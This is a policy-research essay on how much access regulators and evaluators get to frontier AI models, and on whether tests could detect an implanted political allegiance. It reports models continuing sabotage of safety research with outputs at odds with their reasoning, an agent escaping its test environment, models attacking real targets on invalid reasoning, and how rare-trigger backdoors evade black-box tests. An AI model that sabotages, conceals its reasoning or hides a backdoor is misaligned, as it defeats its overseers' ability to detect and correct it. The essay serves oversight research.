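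"Appropriate" is flexible enough that a company could defend black-box access for one risk and access to activations for another. The code is more specific about outside researchers who study a model after its release. It calls for giving them free access to the most capable versions, to their written reasoning and to the versions with the fewest safeguards, all of which is black-box access.

The 20 days are a minimum for tests that a developer arranges and don't limit the Commission. An evaluation under Article 92 has no fixed length, since the Commission's decision sets the conditions of access and the deadline for providing it. The Commission can also evaluate models from companies that haven't signed the code. Meta declined to sign it in 2025 and xAI signed only the safety chapter, but the Act applies to both.

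### What the Commission has done since August

The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026, when it sent requests for information to some developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, did not name them. She told reporters that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent the theft of their models and how much access they give external evaluators, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The replies may contain the fullest account anywhere of the access outside testers have received, though the Commission must protect business secrets. It also wrote to more than 30 companies about copyright. Many had published only a cursory summary of their training data, or none, although the Act requires one.

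The Commission opened a more pointed inquiry after two incidents in the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) broke the news of the investigation. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The scientific panel contributed questions. The office asked about every time a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result.

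*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. This confirms that the Commission had not yet gone beyond Article 91 with OpenAI and Anthropic. There is no public record of any other developer receiving a demand for access under Article 92.

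The inquiry has also exposed a dispute over how far the Act reaches. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that this covers tests inside a laboratory. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still amount to a failure of risk assessment. The dispute matters for implanted allegiances because the exemption could cover a model that a company uses only internally, including one that helps to train its successors. It would matter less for a model already on sale. Either way, the Commission would probably have no authority over a version built solely for an American agency and never offered in Europe.

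Meanwhile the AI Office is exploring a deeper kind of examination. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, invites experts to a workshop in January 2027 on "embedded" evaluations, in which independent evaluators work with a developer for an extended period and have much the same access as its employees. The suggested topics include access to internal-only models, training data and incident records, as well as advance notice of new training methods. Several of these, above all training data, would be valuable in a search for an implanted allegiance. The workshop will also consider whether evaluators could publish what access a company refused them. For now this is a consultation and does not oblige developers to admit evaluators.

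### Whether compulsion works better in Europe

The October requests make a fair case for letting regulators compel disclosure. Two companies cooperated, but the regulator found that they had left out things it needed, and it had a legal way to ask again. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats the power to demand information as the foundation of the system, because the office can't otherwise tell whether a developer is meeting its obligations.

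Voluntary cooperation also has advantages. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers got no request in August because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them for months. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model before the Commission's powers took effect. A company that offers a model can also supply engineers who explain how it works, while a reluctant one may send only what the decision lists. The AI Office also has a more practical limit. According to the same article's title, about 40 of its staff work on AI safety, so it could obtain a frontier model's weights and still lack the staff to examine them properly. It would probably need the outside experts whom Article 92 allows.

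### The bills before Congress

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act has the most explicit access clause of the American proposals and is one of the oldest. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and require developers to take part if their systems cross a threshold of computing power, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers would have to hand over what the programme needs on request, which the bill says may include the underlying code, the training data and the model weights. A developer that deployed a model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

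The bill is not law, but it goes further than the EU's rules in one respect, since it names training data as well as weights and code. With all three, evaluators could look for an allegiance in the model and for the training examples that put it there. The department already runs nuclear weapons laboratories, so it has secure computers and staff used to secret work.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three newer bills that have attracted more attention: the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer; Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act; and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

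The bills differ in how much leverage the regulator would have over a developer. The MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Its regulator might get deep access even under a vague clause, because it could withhold approval until the company let it examine the model. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so its regulator would have less leverage. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, where they could talk to staff and see how a model was made. Most of that act's measures would take 18 months to start.

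Whether evaluators would receive weights, code or training data depends on the wording of each access clause, not on any of these features. An evaluator who works on site at a company may still have only an ordinary account on its model. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise safety frameworks, incident reporting and civil penalties in their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), which gives no details of access.

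Jacobs argues in the announcement that "no industry gets to police itself" and that companies now write their own rules while their models break out of test environments. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and many other organisations made a similar case in a September letter to Senate leaders. They welcomed the voluntary commitments as a step forward but objected that these "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They want audits to be mandatory and independent.

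Defenders of voluntary access can point out that CAISI has received models with reduced safeguards without a statute requiring it. A company may share more with a partner than with a regulator that could use the results to stop a release. A legal power to demand access would help most if the suspected principal runs the company, and would add little if the company is the victim. But a new regulator in the Commerce Department, like CAISI, would be poorly placed to investigate a model's allegiance to the president, however deep its access. The European Commission doesn't have that particular conflict of interest.

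Companies have also drafted bills. In October *Politico* published a leaked bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

Eleven AI bills cleared committee in Congress over the summer, including one that would require outside audits, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The executive branch has moved faster on audits. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report that the White House's AI task force, the "SI Force", has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. These auditors would not be government evaluators, and may see only what their contracts with the developers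 allow.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is in force, but it concerns disclosure. Its fullest duties apply to frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new frontier model, a report summarising their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law protects employee whistleblowers, and each violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million.

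SB 53 gives no state body the right to query a model or hold its weights, and it doesn't require developers to admit outside evaluators. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found the same pattern more widely in the states, where the most demanding bills failed and more modest ones that mirror existing industry practice became law.

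Two of its provisions could still help with an implanted allegiance. Developers must describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification, including by their own staff, which is one way an allegiance could be implanted. An employee who saw someone implant one would also have some legal protection in reporting it. Such a report might help evaluators more than a month of prompting, since they could learn from it what to look for.

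### Inspection rights in purchasing contracts

A government that buys a model can also ask for access as a condition of sale, but American policy has so far tended to avoid this. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order directed officials to let vendors show this through system prompts, specifications, evaluations and similar documents, and, where practicable, to avoid requiring them to disclose model weights. Such documents might reveal a slant that a company had chosen openly, but they would be unlikely to reveal an implanted allegiance, because whoever concealed it would have kept it out of them.

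In March 2026 CAISI reached an understanding with the General Services Administration, which does much of the federal government's buying. Such an understanding can bring CAISI's evaluators into purchasing decisions, but it can't bind a supplier, whose duties come from its contract. There is no public record of a federal contract clause that entitles an agency to inspect the weights of a commercial frontier model, though classified contracts might contain one.

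Procurement has an advantage over general legislation. An agency could ask for access to the exact version it will use, an earlier checkpoint, and a way to confirm that later updates had not replaced that version. A vendor that refused would lose the sale. This leverage is weaker when only two or three companies can supply what the agency wants, and it disappears once the agency depends on the product.

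### Britain's postponed bill

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. That November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told a *Financial Times* conference that the voluntary testing agreements were working, but that a bill would make them legally binding and turn the institute into a body independent of ministers. The government then delayed the bill. According to press reports, it did so partly to stay aligned with the Trump administration and avoid driving AI companies away.

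The worry about companies has some basis, because Britain is a much smaller market than the EU and a developer that disliked a compulsory test could release its model there late or not at all. UK AISI has also gained access by being useful to developers, for instance by finding flaws in their safeguards before release. But a company can end a voluntary arrangement just when a test becomes awkward, and an evaluator's independence from ministers would matter if a minister were the suspected principal.

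Making the existing agreements binding would not by itself give the institute deeper access. To enforce even Google DeepMind's memorandum, a court would first have to decide what "priority technical access" means. A British statute would need a list like the one in the EU's implementing rules to give evaluators a right to weights or activations.

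## What evaluators received in particular tests

No statute gives American and British evaluators access to models, so they have had to work with whatever each developer offered, which has varied from model to model. In their first joint tests, in late 2024, the two institutes examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October, and OpenAI's o1 before its full release in December. They tested both models' capabilities in biology, hacking and software development, and also tested how well Claude's safeguards held up. The evaluators set tasks, gave the model software tools and graded the results, all of which is possible with black-box access. They had each model for a limited period before release and did not publish how long.

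The British AI Security Institute asked for more than this in its 2024 post *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. It wanted a helpful-only version of each model alongside the one due for release, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and fine-tuning through an interface. It also asked for regular talks with developers' engineers and the results of developers' internal tests, but not for activations or weights. The institute wanted to find the upper limit of what a model can do, so fine-tuning meant extra training on, for example, biology questions to see how far the score would rise. It already listed fine-tuning among its methods, but it did not name the models it had fine-tuned, which may have been open-weight.

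According to the same post, automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including the time staff need to check and report the results, and the most thorough assessments take several weeks. To save time, the institute was considering running most of its tests on a "proxy", an earlier model similar enough to the one the company would release. Using a proxy is reasonable for measuring ability, but it would miss an allegiance added later.

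### The company accounts of September 2025

By the following year the institute had received much of what it asked for. On 12 September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with the two government bodies. These accounts remain the most detailed public descriptions of access to closed models.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers two projects. In the larger one, UK AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. OpenAI gave the testers helpful-only variants, prototypes of unreleased safeguards, and its internal policy guidance on biological misuse. They could also read the reasoning of its monitors, separate models that check conversations for signs of misuse. OpenAI turned off particular protections, including the system that bans accounts, so the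 testers could examine one component at a time. The work began in May and continued through both products' releases in July and August, with roughly weekly meetings. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses.

CAISI's project was narrower. Its staff received early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped them understand how the system was built, and then tested whether an outsider could take control of the released product. They found two security vulnerabilities, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. OpenAI had also worked with CAISI for more than a year on measuring its models' abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology, but OpenAI's account gives no details of the access CAISI had for that work.

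Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access for both bodies. They tested several versions of the company's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. Anthropic supplied configurations ranging from unprotected to fully safeguarded, as well as helpful-only variants. It shared documents on how the safeguards were built, their known weaknesses and exactly which requests its policy prohibited. The testers also had direct access to the classifiers' scores, which showed how close a prompt had come to being blocked. During critical phases, they and Anthropic communicated daily.

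The classifier scores are the closest thing to grey-box access in either account. Charnock and colleagues place filter responses at AL2, their middle level. But the scores show how the filter rated a conversation, not how the model arrived at its answer. A filter built to detect weapons requests would not be expected to flag an intelligence briefing that subtly favoured someone. The monitors' reasoning has the same limitation.

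Government sources confirm this only briefly. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says both companies provided "in-depth model access", including non-public tools and details of safeguards. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that the work took place and refers readers to the companies' posts. Public information about the depth of CAISI's access in these projects therefore comes from the companies it was testing.

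Neither company mentions fine-tuning, token probabilities, activations, weights or training data. Both were advertising how open they had been, and OpenAI called the projects "some of the deepest public-private collaborations" of their kind. They would probably have mentioned it if they had, for example, let a government read their models' activations.

### Testing whether a model sabotages research

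Safeguard tests deal with what a malicious user can get out of a model. UK AISI has also tested what models do of their own accord, which is closer to the problem of an implanted allegiance. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) examined whether four models would sabotage AI safety research: an unreleased snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, two older Claude models (Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5), and OpenAI's GPT-5.

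In each scenario, the tested model played a research assistant inside an AI company. A second model wrote the user's messages and invented the results of any commands, and it could rewind the conversation to try another approach. In some scenarios, the tested model faced the threat of replacement. To make the setting realistic, the team reverse-engineered Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from the outside by inspecting the requests it sent to the company's servers, and then imitated it.

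In 2025, the institute could read the full written reasoning of the Anthropic models but not of GPT-5, OpenAI's main model. In another project that year, it could read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitors. The institute also had problems with the availability of the unreleased Claude preview, so it had to use the released Opus 4.5 instead for one comparison.

None of the four models clearly sabotaged the research. A grading model flagged some transcripts, but people reviewed a sample of these and found only false alarms. The institute warned that a model inclined to sabotage might do so only when confident of escaping detection, or might "await some other trigger". The institute was in effect describing an activation condition and acknowledging that its method could miss one.

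According to Charnock and colleagues, UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. UK AISI estimates that this is enough time to run its lightest automated tests but barely enough to check the results. Charnock and colleagues set the minimum at 20 business days.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The best-documented test of 2026 was of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April and kept from general release because of its hacking ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report that accompanied the model, describes external tests by "government organizations" and others without naming the governments. One unnamed partner tested two unreleased checkpoints for sabotage of safety research, with access to their full written reasoning. The partner's figures match those in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage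 AI safety research*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), so the partner was almost certainly AISI.

By then the institute had 297 scenarios and a new kind of test. It gave the model a work history in which an earlier model had begun to sabotage a project, then watched whether the tested model would correct the damage or continue the sabotage. The earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview actively continued it in 12% of cases and the later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its outputs were inconsistent with its private reasoning. This mismatch is useful evidence of concealment, and evaluators can find it only by reading the reasoning. A pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7 never continued the sabotage in the same test. No model started sabotage on its own.

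The institute compared two checkpoints and found that the model's behavior had changed during training, although it could compare only what the two versions wrote. Results from the first checkpoint would have misdescribed the second, which illustrates a risk of testing early versions.

How long the institute had the model is not public. Anthropic gave its own staff the first early version on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, and external testers probably did not receive it sooner. Anthropic reported that outside tests of the model's ability to do AI research were "severely time constrained", but did not say who ran them.

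UK AISI also tested Mythos Preview's hacking in a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, and the model completed every step in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026). The same source reports that CAISI evaluated the model too. The depth of CAISI's access is not on the public record. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that UK AISI was the only non-American government body to receive the model for safety testing. UK AISI published its findings six days after the announcement.

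As far as its report shows, only Anthropic examined the model's internals. A section on "white-box analyses" describes how Anthropic monitored activations in training transcripts and studied what happened inside the model during destructive actions. Anthropic also tried suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested.

That last experiment bears on the largest uncertainty in UK AISI's results, which is whether Mythos Preview behaved better because it suspected a test. When asked to tell real transcripts from imitations of similar tasks, the model was right 78% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Someone who can change the model's activations can weaken the suspicion and see whether the behaviour changes, which is impossible with prompts and written reasoning alone. The developer could do this, but on the public evidence the government evaluator could not.

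Anthropic divided the work similarly for Claude Opus 4.5. Its report lists "unsupervised model diffing", a comparison of two models' internals, under Anthropic's own monitoring results, and UK AISI's tests in a separate section. Anthropic also did its own review of training data. Model diffing would be especially valuable in a search for an allegiance because it can point to changes that nobody thought to ask about.

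### Later Claude, GPT and Gemini models

UK AISI tested Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, in July 2026. Anthropic had already lifted the relevant safeguards in this version for a small group of trusted partners. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that the institute disabled the providers' cyber safeguards and gave the models internet access. Agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of those actions. One agent tried to slip harmful code into a real open-source project, but a person rejected it. Anthropic later paused some external cyber evaluations.

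The institute then investigated why the model had behaved this way. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, recreated the incident in simulation, analysed what the model did and wrote, and asked it about the limits of its task. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The methods in the paper's summary are all behavioural. They showed that the model's explanations were unreliable, which is a reason to want evidence from its activations as well. A model with a hidden allegiance might also give a plausible but false reason for helping its principal.

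The public record on OpenAI's recent models consists mainly of hacking tests. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told IT Pro in September 2026 that UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra the previous week, before its public release. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, covers those two models and GPT-5.6 Sol, all with cyber safeguards disabled. The models had to find a way into a simulated company network in which the testers had not deliberately planted a weakness.

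Evaluators' access to Google's Gemini models is the least documented. The New York Times includes Gemini among the models in which the institute found safety gaps, and Google said when it launched Gemini 3 in November 2025 that it had given the institute early access. Neither statement shows whether the institute could do more than send prompts.

Evaluators seem to get even less information about training. The New York Times reported that UK AISI's researchers do not receive information about how the top models are trained and created. This is compatible with Anthropic's account, because the documents Anthropic shared were about safeguards.

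### When developers withheld a model

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to UK AISI first. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, relaying a *Financial Times* story, described this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release evaluations of its models. Similar American organisations got access. Anthropic said that the model was available only to a set of US organisations, and that it was working with the US government to widen access.

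Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and describes Mythos 5.1 as the same model with more permissive safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. The institute could therefore question the underlying model as an ordinary customer, which limited the practical loss. It still lost the chance to report problems before release, access to the version that answers more freely, and any special access it might have received, such as to the model's full written reasoning.

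The reason became clearer three weeks later, on 24 September, when *Politico* reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until American officials had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. In *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Stan (2026) reports that a senior official said these are "American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The stated aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) connects the request to three models the companies launched on 22 September: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

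The official's account does not settle why the institute missed Mythos 5.1. The institute tested GPT-6 Astra before release at about the same time, which is consistent with a policy covering every model only if American officials had already finished with Astra. The July incident, after which Anthropic paused some outside testing, may also have contributed. The policy is the likelier explanation, given Anthropic's remark about coordinating with the government.

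On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed the short-lived restriction, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that the institute would keep its pre-release access. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as "very confident" of testing the latest models, but he would not promise that the arrangement would be permanent, given Britain's reliance on "someone else's technology".

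The institute's December report on GPT-6.2 Astra is evidence that it again had access to a recent American model with safeguards disabled, though the report's summary does not give the date of access. No public record shows whether the institute later received Mythos 5.1, or whether it examined Opus 5.5, Sol or Luna before they went on sale.

The episode matters more for a search for implanted allegiances than for a test of hacking ability. If a model were suspected of being loyal to someone in the American government, an American veto over when British evaluators see the model would weaken one of the few independent official checks.

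*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that nothing requires anyone to tell the British Parliament or public when a developer declines to provide a model before release. In September, they learned of such a refusal from newspapers.

### The tests side by side

The table lists the deepest access publicly described for each test. "With reasoning" means the evaluators could read the model's full written reasoning.

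| Model and evaluator | Deepest access described | Time | Question asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both institutes (2024) | Black-box | Limited period before release | Capabilities and strength of safeguards |
| o1, both institutes (2024) | Black-box | Limited period before release | Capabilities |
| GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, UK AISI (2025) | Safeguard-free variant, with the monitors' reasoning | From May through the August release | Can users get past the biological safeguards? |
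| ChatGPT Agent, CAISI (2025) | Black-box | Early access, then testing after release | Can an outsider take over the agent? |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, CAISI and UK AISI (2025) | Safeguard-free variant, with classifier scores | Repeated tests, length undisclosed | Can users get past the safeguards? |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, UK AISI (2025) | Black-box, with reasoning | Under a week before release | Does it sabotage safety research? |
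| Claude Opus 4.5 snapshot, UK AISI (2025) | Black-box, with reasoning | Undisclosed | Does it sabotage safety research? |
| Gemini 3, UK AISI (2025) | Undisclosed | Early access, length undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, UK AISI (2026) | Black-box, with reasoning; two checkpoints | Probably under six weeks before release | Can it hack, and does it sabotage safety research? |
| Claude Mythos Preview, CAISI (2026) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Can it hack? |
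| Claude Opus 4.7 snapshot, UK AISI (2026) | Black-box, with reasoning | Undisclosed | Does it sabotage safety research? |
| Claude Mythos 5, UK AISI (2026) | Safeguard-free variant | Undisclosed | Can it hack, and later why did it attack real people? |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, UK AISI (2026) | None before release | None | None |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, UK AISI (2026) | Safeguard-free variant | Undisclosed; Astra at least partly before release | Can it hack? |

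No public record shows that evaluators received fine-tuning access, token probabilities, activations or weights in any of these tests. Black-box access is common outside government too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls it typical of most current third-party evaluations.

### Whether anyone looked for an allegiance

There is also no public record that any of these tests looked for an implanted allegiance. The sabotage tests came closest, because they examined how a model behaved when it could deceive the people it worked for. But their scenarios were all about AI research, and several put the model's own survival at stake, so a model loyal to a state governor, for example, would have had no occasion to show that loyalty.

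Anthropic's own tests of Mythos Preview came closer in one respect to a search for implanted allegiances. The company ran about 2,300 automated investigations of each model, using other models to question it and score its behaviour. One score measured "self-serving bias", meaning subtle favouritism towards the model itself or its developer. Another measured whether the model repeated propaganda for governments with poor records on free speech. Anthropic found that self-serving bias was rarer than in earlier models, and that almost all of what remained was an occasional reluctance to disparage Anthropic or act against its interests. The company thought that training the model to associate the name Claude with admirable qualities might have unintentionally caused this.

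This favouritism was apparently accidental and Anthropic published it, so it is not an implanted allegiance as defined here. But it shows that evaluators can look for favouritism by name and detect a weak form from outputs alone, at least when no special condition is needed to activate it. In this case, Anthropic was measuring favouritism towards itself. The two scores would not cover loyalty to a private individual or to a government with a good record on free speech.

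A government body may have run a similar search without telling anyone. The New York Times reported that UK AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview didn't name the institute, and readers could identify it only because it published the same figures itself. Anthropic also redacted parts of a separate risk assessment of the model and promised to show the redacted text to some external reviewers. Evaluators searching for an allegiance would also have good reason to keep their methods secret, because whoever had implanted it could use the details to hide it better.

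When a source doesn't mention deeper access, how strongly that suggests evaluators lacked it depends on the source. Souly and colleagues were careful to record which models' reasoning they could read, so they would probably have mentioned activations had they used them. An omission from a two-sentence acknowledgement in a developer's system card is weaker evidence, since the acknowledgement may give only the result. CAISI's silence since June 2026, when the administration paused its public reports, is weaker still.

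## What each level of access can reveal in principle

An evaluator who sees only a model's answers will notice an allegiance only if the model acts on it during a test. Suppose it does so in a fraction p of test conversations. Each conversation then misses the allegiance with probability 1 − p. If the conversations are independent, all n of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing it at least once is

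1 − (1 − p)^n.

For an allegiance that shows in one conversation in a million, 100,000 tests give a chance of about 9.5%.

| How often the allegiance shows | 1,000 tests | 100,000 tests | 2 million tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 9.5% | 86% |

In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) calculates that a tester needs at least ln(1/η)/p conversations to keep the chance of missing a hidden behavior below η, where p is the chance that any one conversation reveals it. If η is 5% and p is one in a million, the tester needs at least about three million conversations.

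### What a clean result excludes

If none of the 100,000 conversations shows anything suspicious, the evaluator can rule out, with 95% confidence, an allegiance that shows more often than about 3 times in 100,000, because one that frequent would have appeared at least once with 95% probability. (The limit is roughly 3/n for any large n.) Rarer behaviour remains possible and could still occur many times in deployment. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, while deployed models answer billions a day. If the allegiance showed in one conversation in a million, a billion conversations would include about a thousand disloyal ones.

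A more serious problem is that p is the frequency among tests, which may be far lower than among users. With the model that favours the governor only when the reader sits on the budget committee, perhaps one random test in a million mentions the committee, but half the people using the model in a legislative office belong to it. The risk in that office is then one half if somebody has tampered with the model and zero if nobody has. By Srivastava's bound, any method of estimating that risk from 100,000 random tests will, in the worst case, be wrong by at least 0.11 on average.

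Choosing each prompt based on earlier answers does not always help. Srivastava considers an activation condition that covers an effectively random set of inputs, where the other answers don't show whether the tester is getting close. The chance of triggering it in n attempts is at most n × p, or 10% here. Real activation conditions should be easier to guess, because whoever implants an allegiance wants it to operate where it benefits the principal.

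### Working through a list of suspects

An evaluator can use such guesses to test a list of possible principals and conditions systematically, as Lamerton and Roger suggest. A list of 200 principals and 500 activation conditions gives 100,000 pairs. At 20 conversations per pair, the number they used in their automated audits, testing every pair would take two million conversations.

Lamerton and Roger call a brute-force search over even a moderately broad list "computationally prohibitive". That may be too pessimistic for a government. If each conversation took a minute and 100 ran at once, two million conversations would take two weeks. That would fit into 20 business days, but not into the week or less that UK AISI had with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

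It is harder to know whether the right pair is on the list. Banerjee and Aarne describe a backdoor that activates only when two triggers occur together, one of them a phrase that a laboratory's own tests would not contain. If the evaluator had to try every combination of two conditions from the 500, the sweep would grow to about 499 million conversations. If a whistleblower named the principal, however, 10,000 conversations would be enough to test each of the 500 conditions on its own.

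Twenty conversations are enough to detect an allegiance that shows in 70% of the cases where it should. If it shows in only 1%, they will miss it about 82% of the time, even with the right principal and condition. False alarms are also a problem, since Lamerton and Roger found that models nobody had tampered with sometimes gave loyal-looking answers to extreme prompts. If 1% of the pairs looked suspicious by accident, the evaluator would have 1,000 false leads. Running the same prompts through a clean model would rule out many of them, but would double the total to four million conversations.

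### What token probabilities add

Suppose a particular reply praising the governor's budget has a 1 in 10,000 chance on a given prompt. An evaluator who can only sample replies needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it once. An evaluator with access to token probabilities can calculate that chance in one run, by feeding in the prompt and reply together and multiplying the probabilities the model gives to each successive token of the reply. If the reply has four tokens at 10% each, the product is 1 in 10,000. This requires an interface that reports the probability of any token the evaluator supplies, not just the most likely few.

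Jones and colleagues measured rare outputs in this way. They caution that the probability of one exact wording may not reflect how often a model conveys the same content, since the model could praise the budget in thousands of other sentences. They also found that the highest probabilities in a set of prompts grow predictably as the set grows. They could forecast the risk across 90,000 prompts from a sample of 900, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

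Those forecasts assume that the test prompts resemble the ones users will send, which may not hold if the allegiance has an activation condition. An evaluator who never mentions the committee would see an accurate probability for "balanced" that reveals nothing about the allegiance. On everyday conversations, Lamerton and Roger's models differed from the original by less than 0.006 nats per token on average, where zero means identical probabilities.

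### Why a safeguard-free variant helps little

Access to safeguard-free variants is the deepest on public record for several government tests, but it is poorly suited to this search. A model that slants a budget briefing is not refusing anything, so removing its refusals may not remove or expose the slant. Developers can change how a model refuses without changing the rest of its training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes two variants that OpenAI researchers intended to differ only in their safety training. An allegiance that entered through the shared training data could be present in both.

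The variant may not have the same weights as the deployed model. Switching off external filters leaves the weights unchanged, but a helpful-only version has had different training. A version split off early in training could lack an allegiance added later. If the developer removed the refusals by further training, that training might weaken the allegiance or change when it appears.

A variant without safeguards could help if a filter was blocking the evidence. Lamerton and Roger's models encouraged users to commit political violence, and an output filter might block such an answer before an evaluator saw it. But a helpful-only model may go along with extreme requests on anybody's behalf, which would make it harder to measure how differently the model treats its principal and everyone else.

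### What access to the model's internals makes measurable

Fine-tuning lets an evaluator measure how readily a model learns something. A model that needs fewer examples to learn to favour one governor than another may already have been leaning towards the first. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) uses fine-tuning to search for backdoors. The auditor in that paper has no access to the original training data, knows nothing about the trigger and is limited to light training. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that fine-tuning can also bring back abilities that a developer tried to train away. It might bring out a concealed disposition too.

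Activations can contain information that never appears in the model's answer. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might pander to its users' politics. With prompts alone, an auditor can only collect answers that look even-handed. The auditor has stronger evidence that the model won't treat conservatives and liberals differently if a classifier also can't tell from the activations which of the two a user is. If the classifier can tell, that is much weaker evidence of pandering, because a model may have ordinary reasons to register facts about its users. A model drafting a budget note, for example, has ordinary reasons to register that the reader sits on the committee, so finding this in its activations would only be a reason to investigate further.

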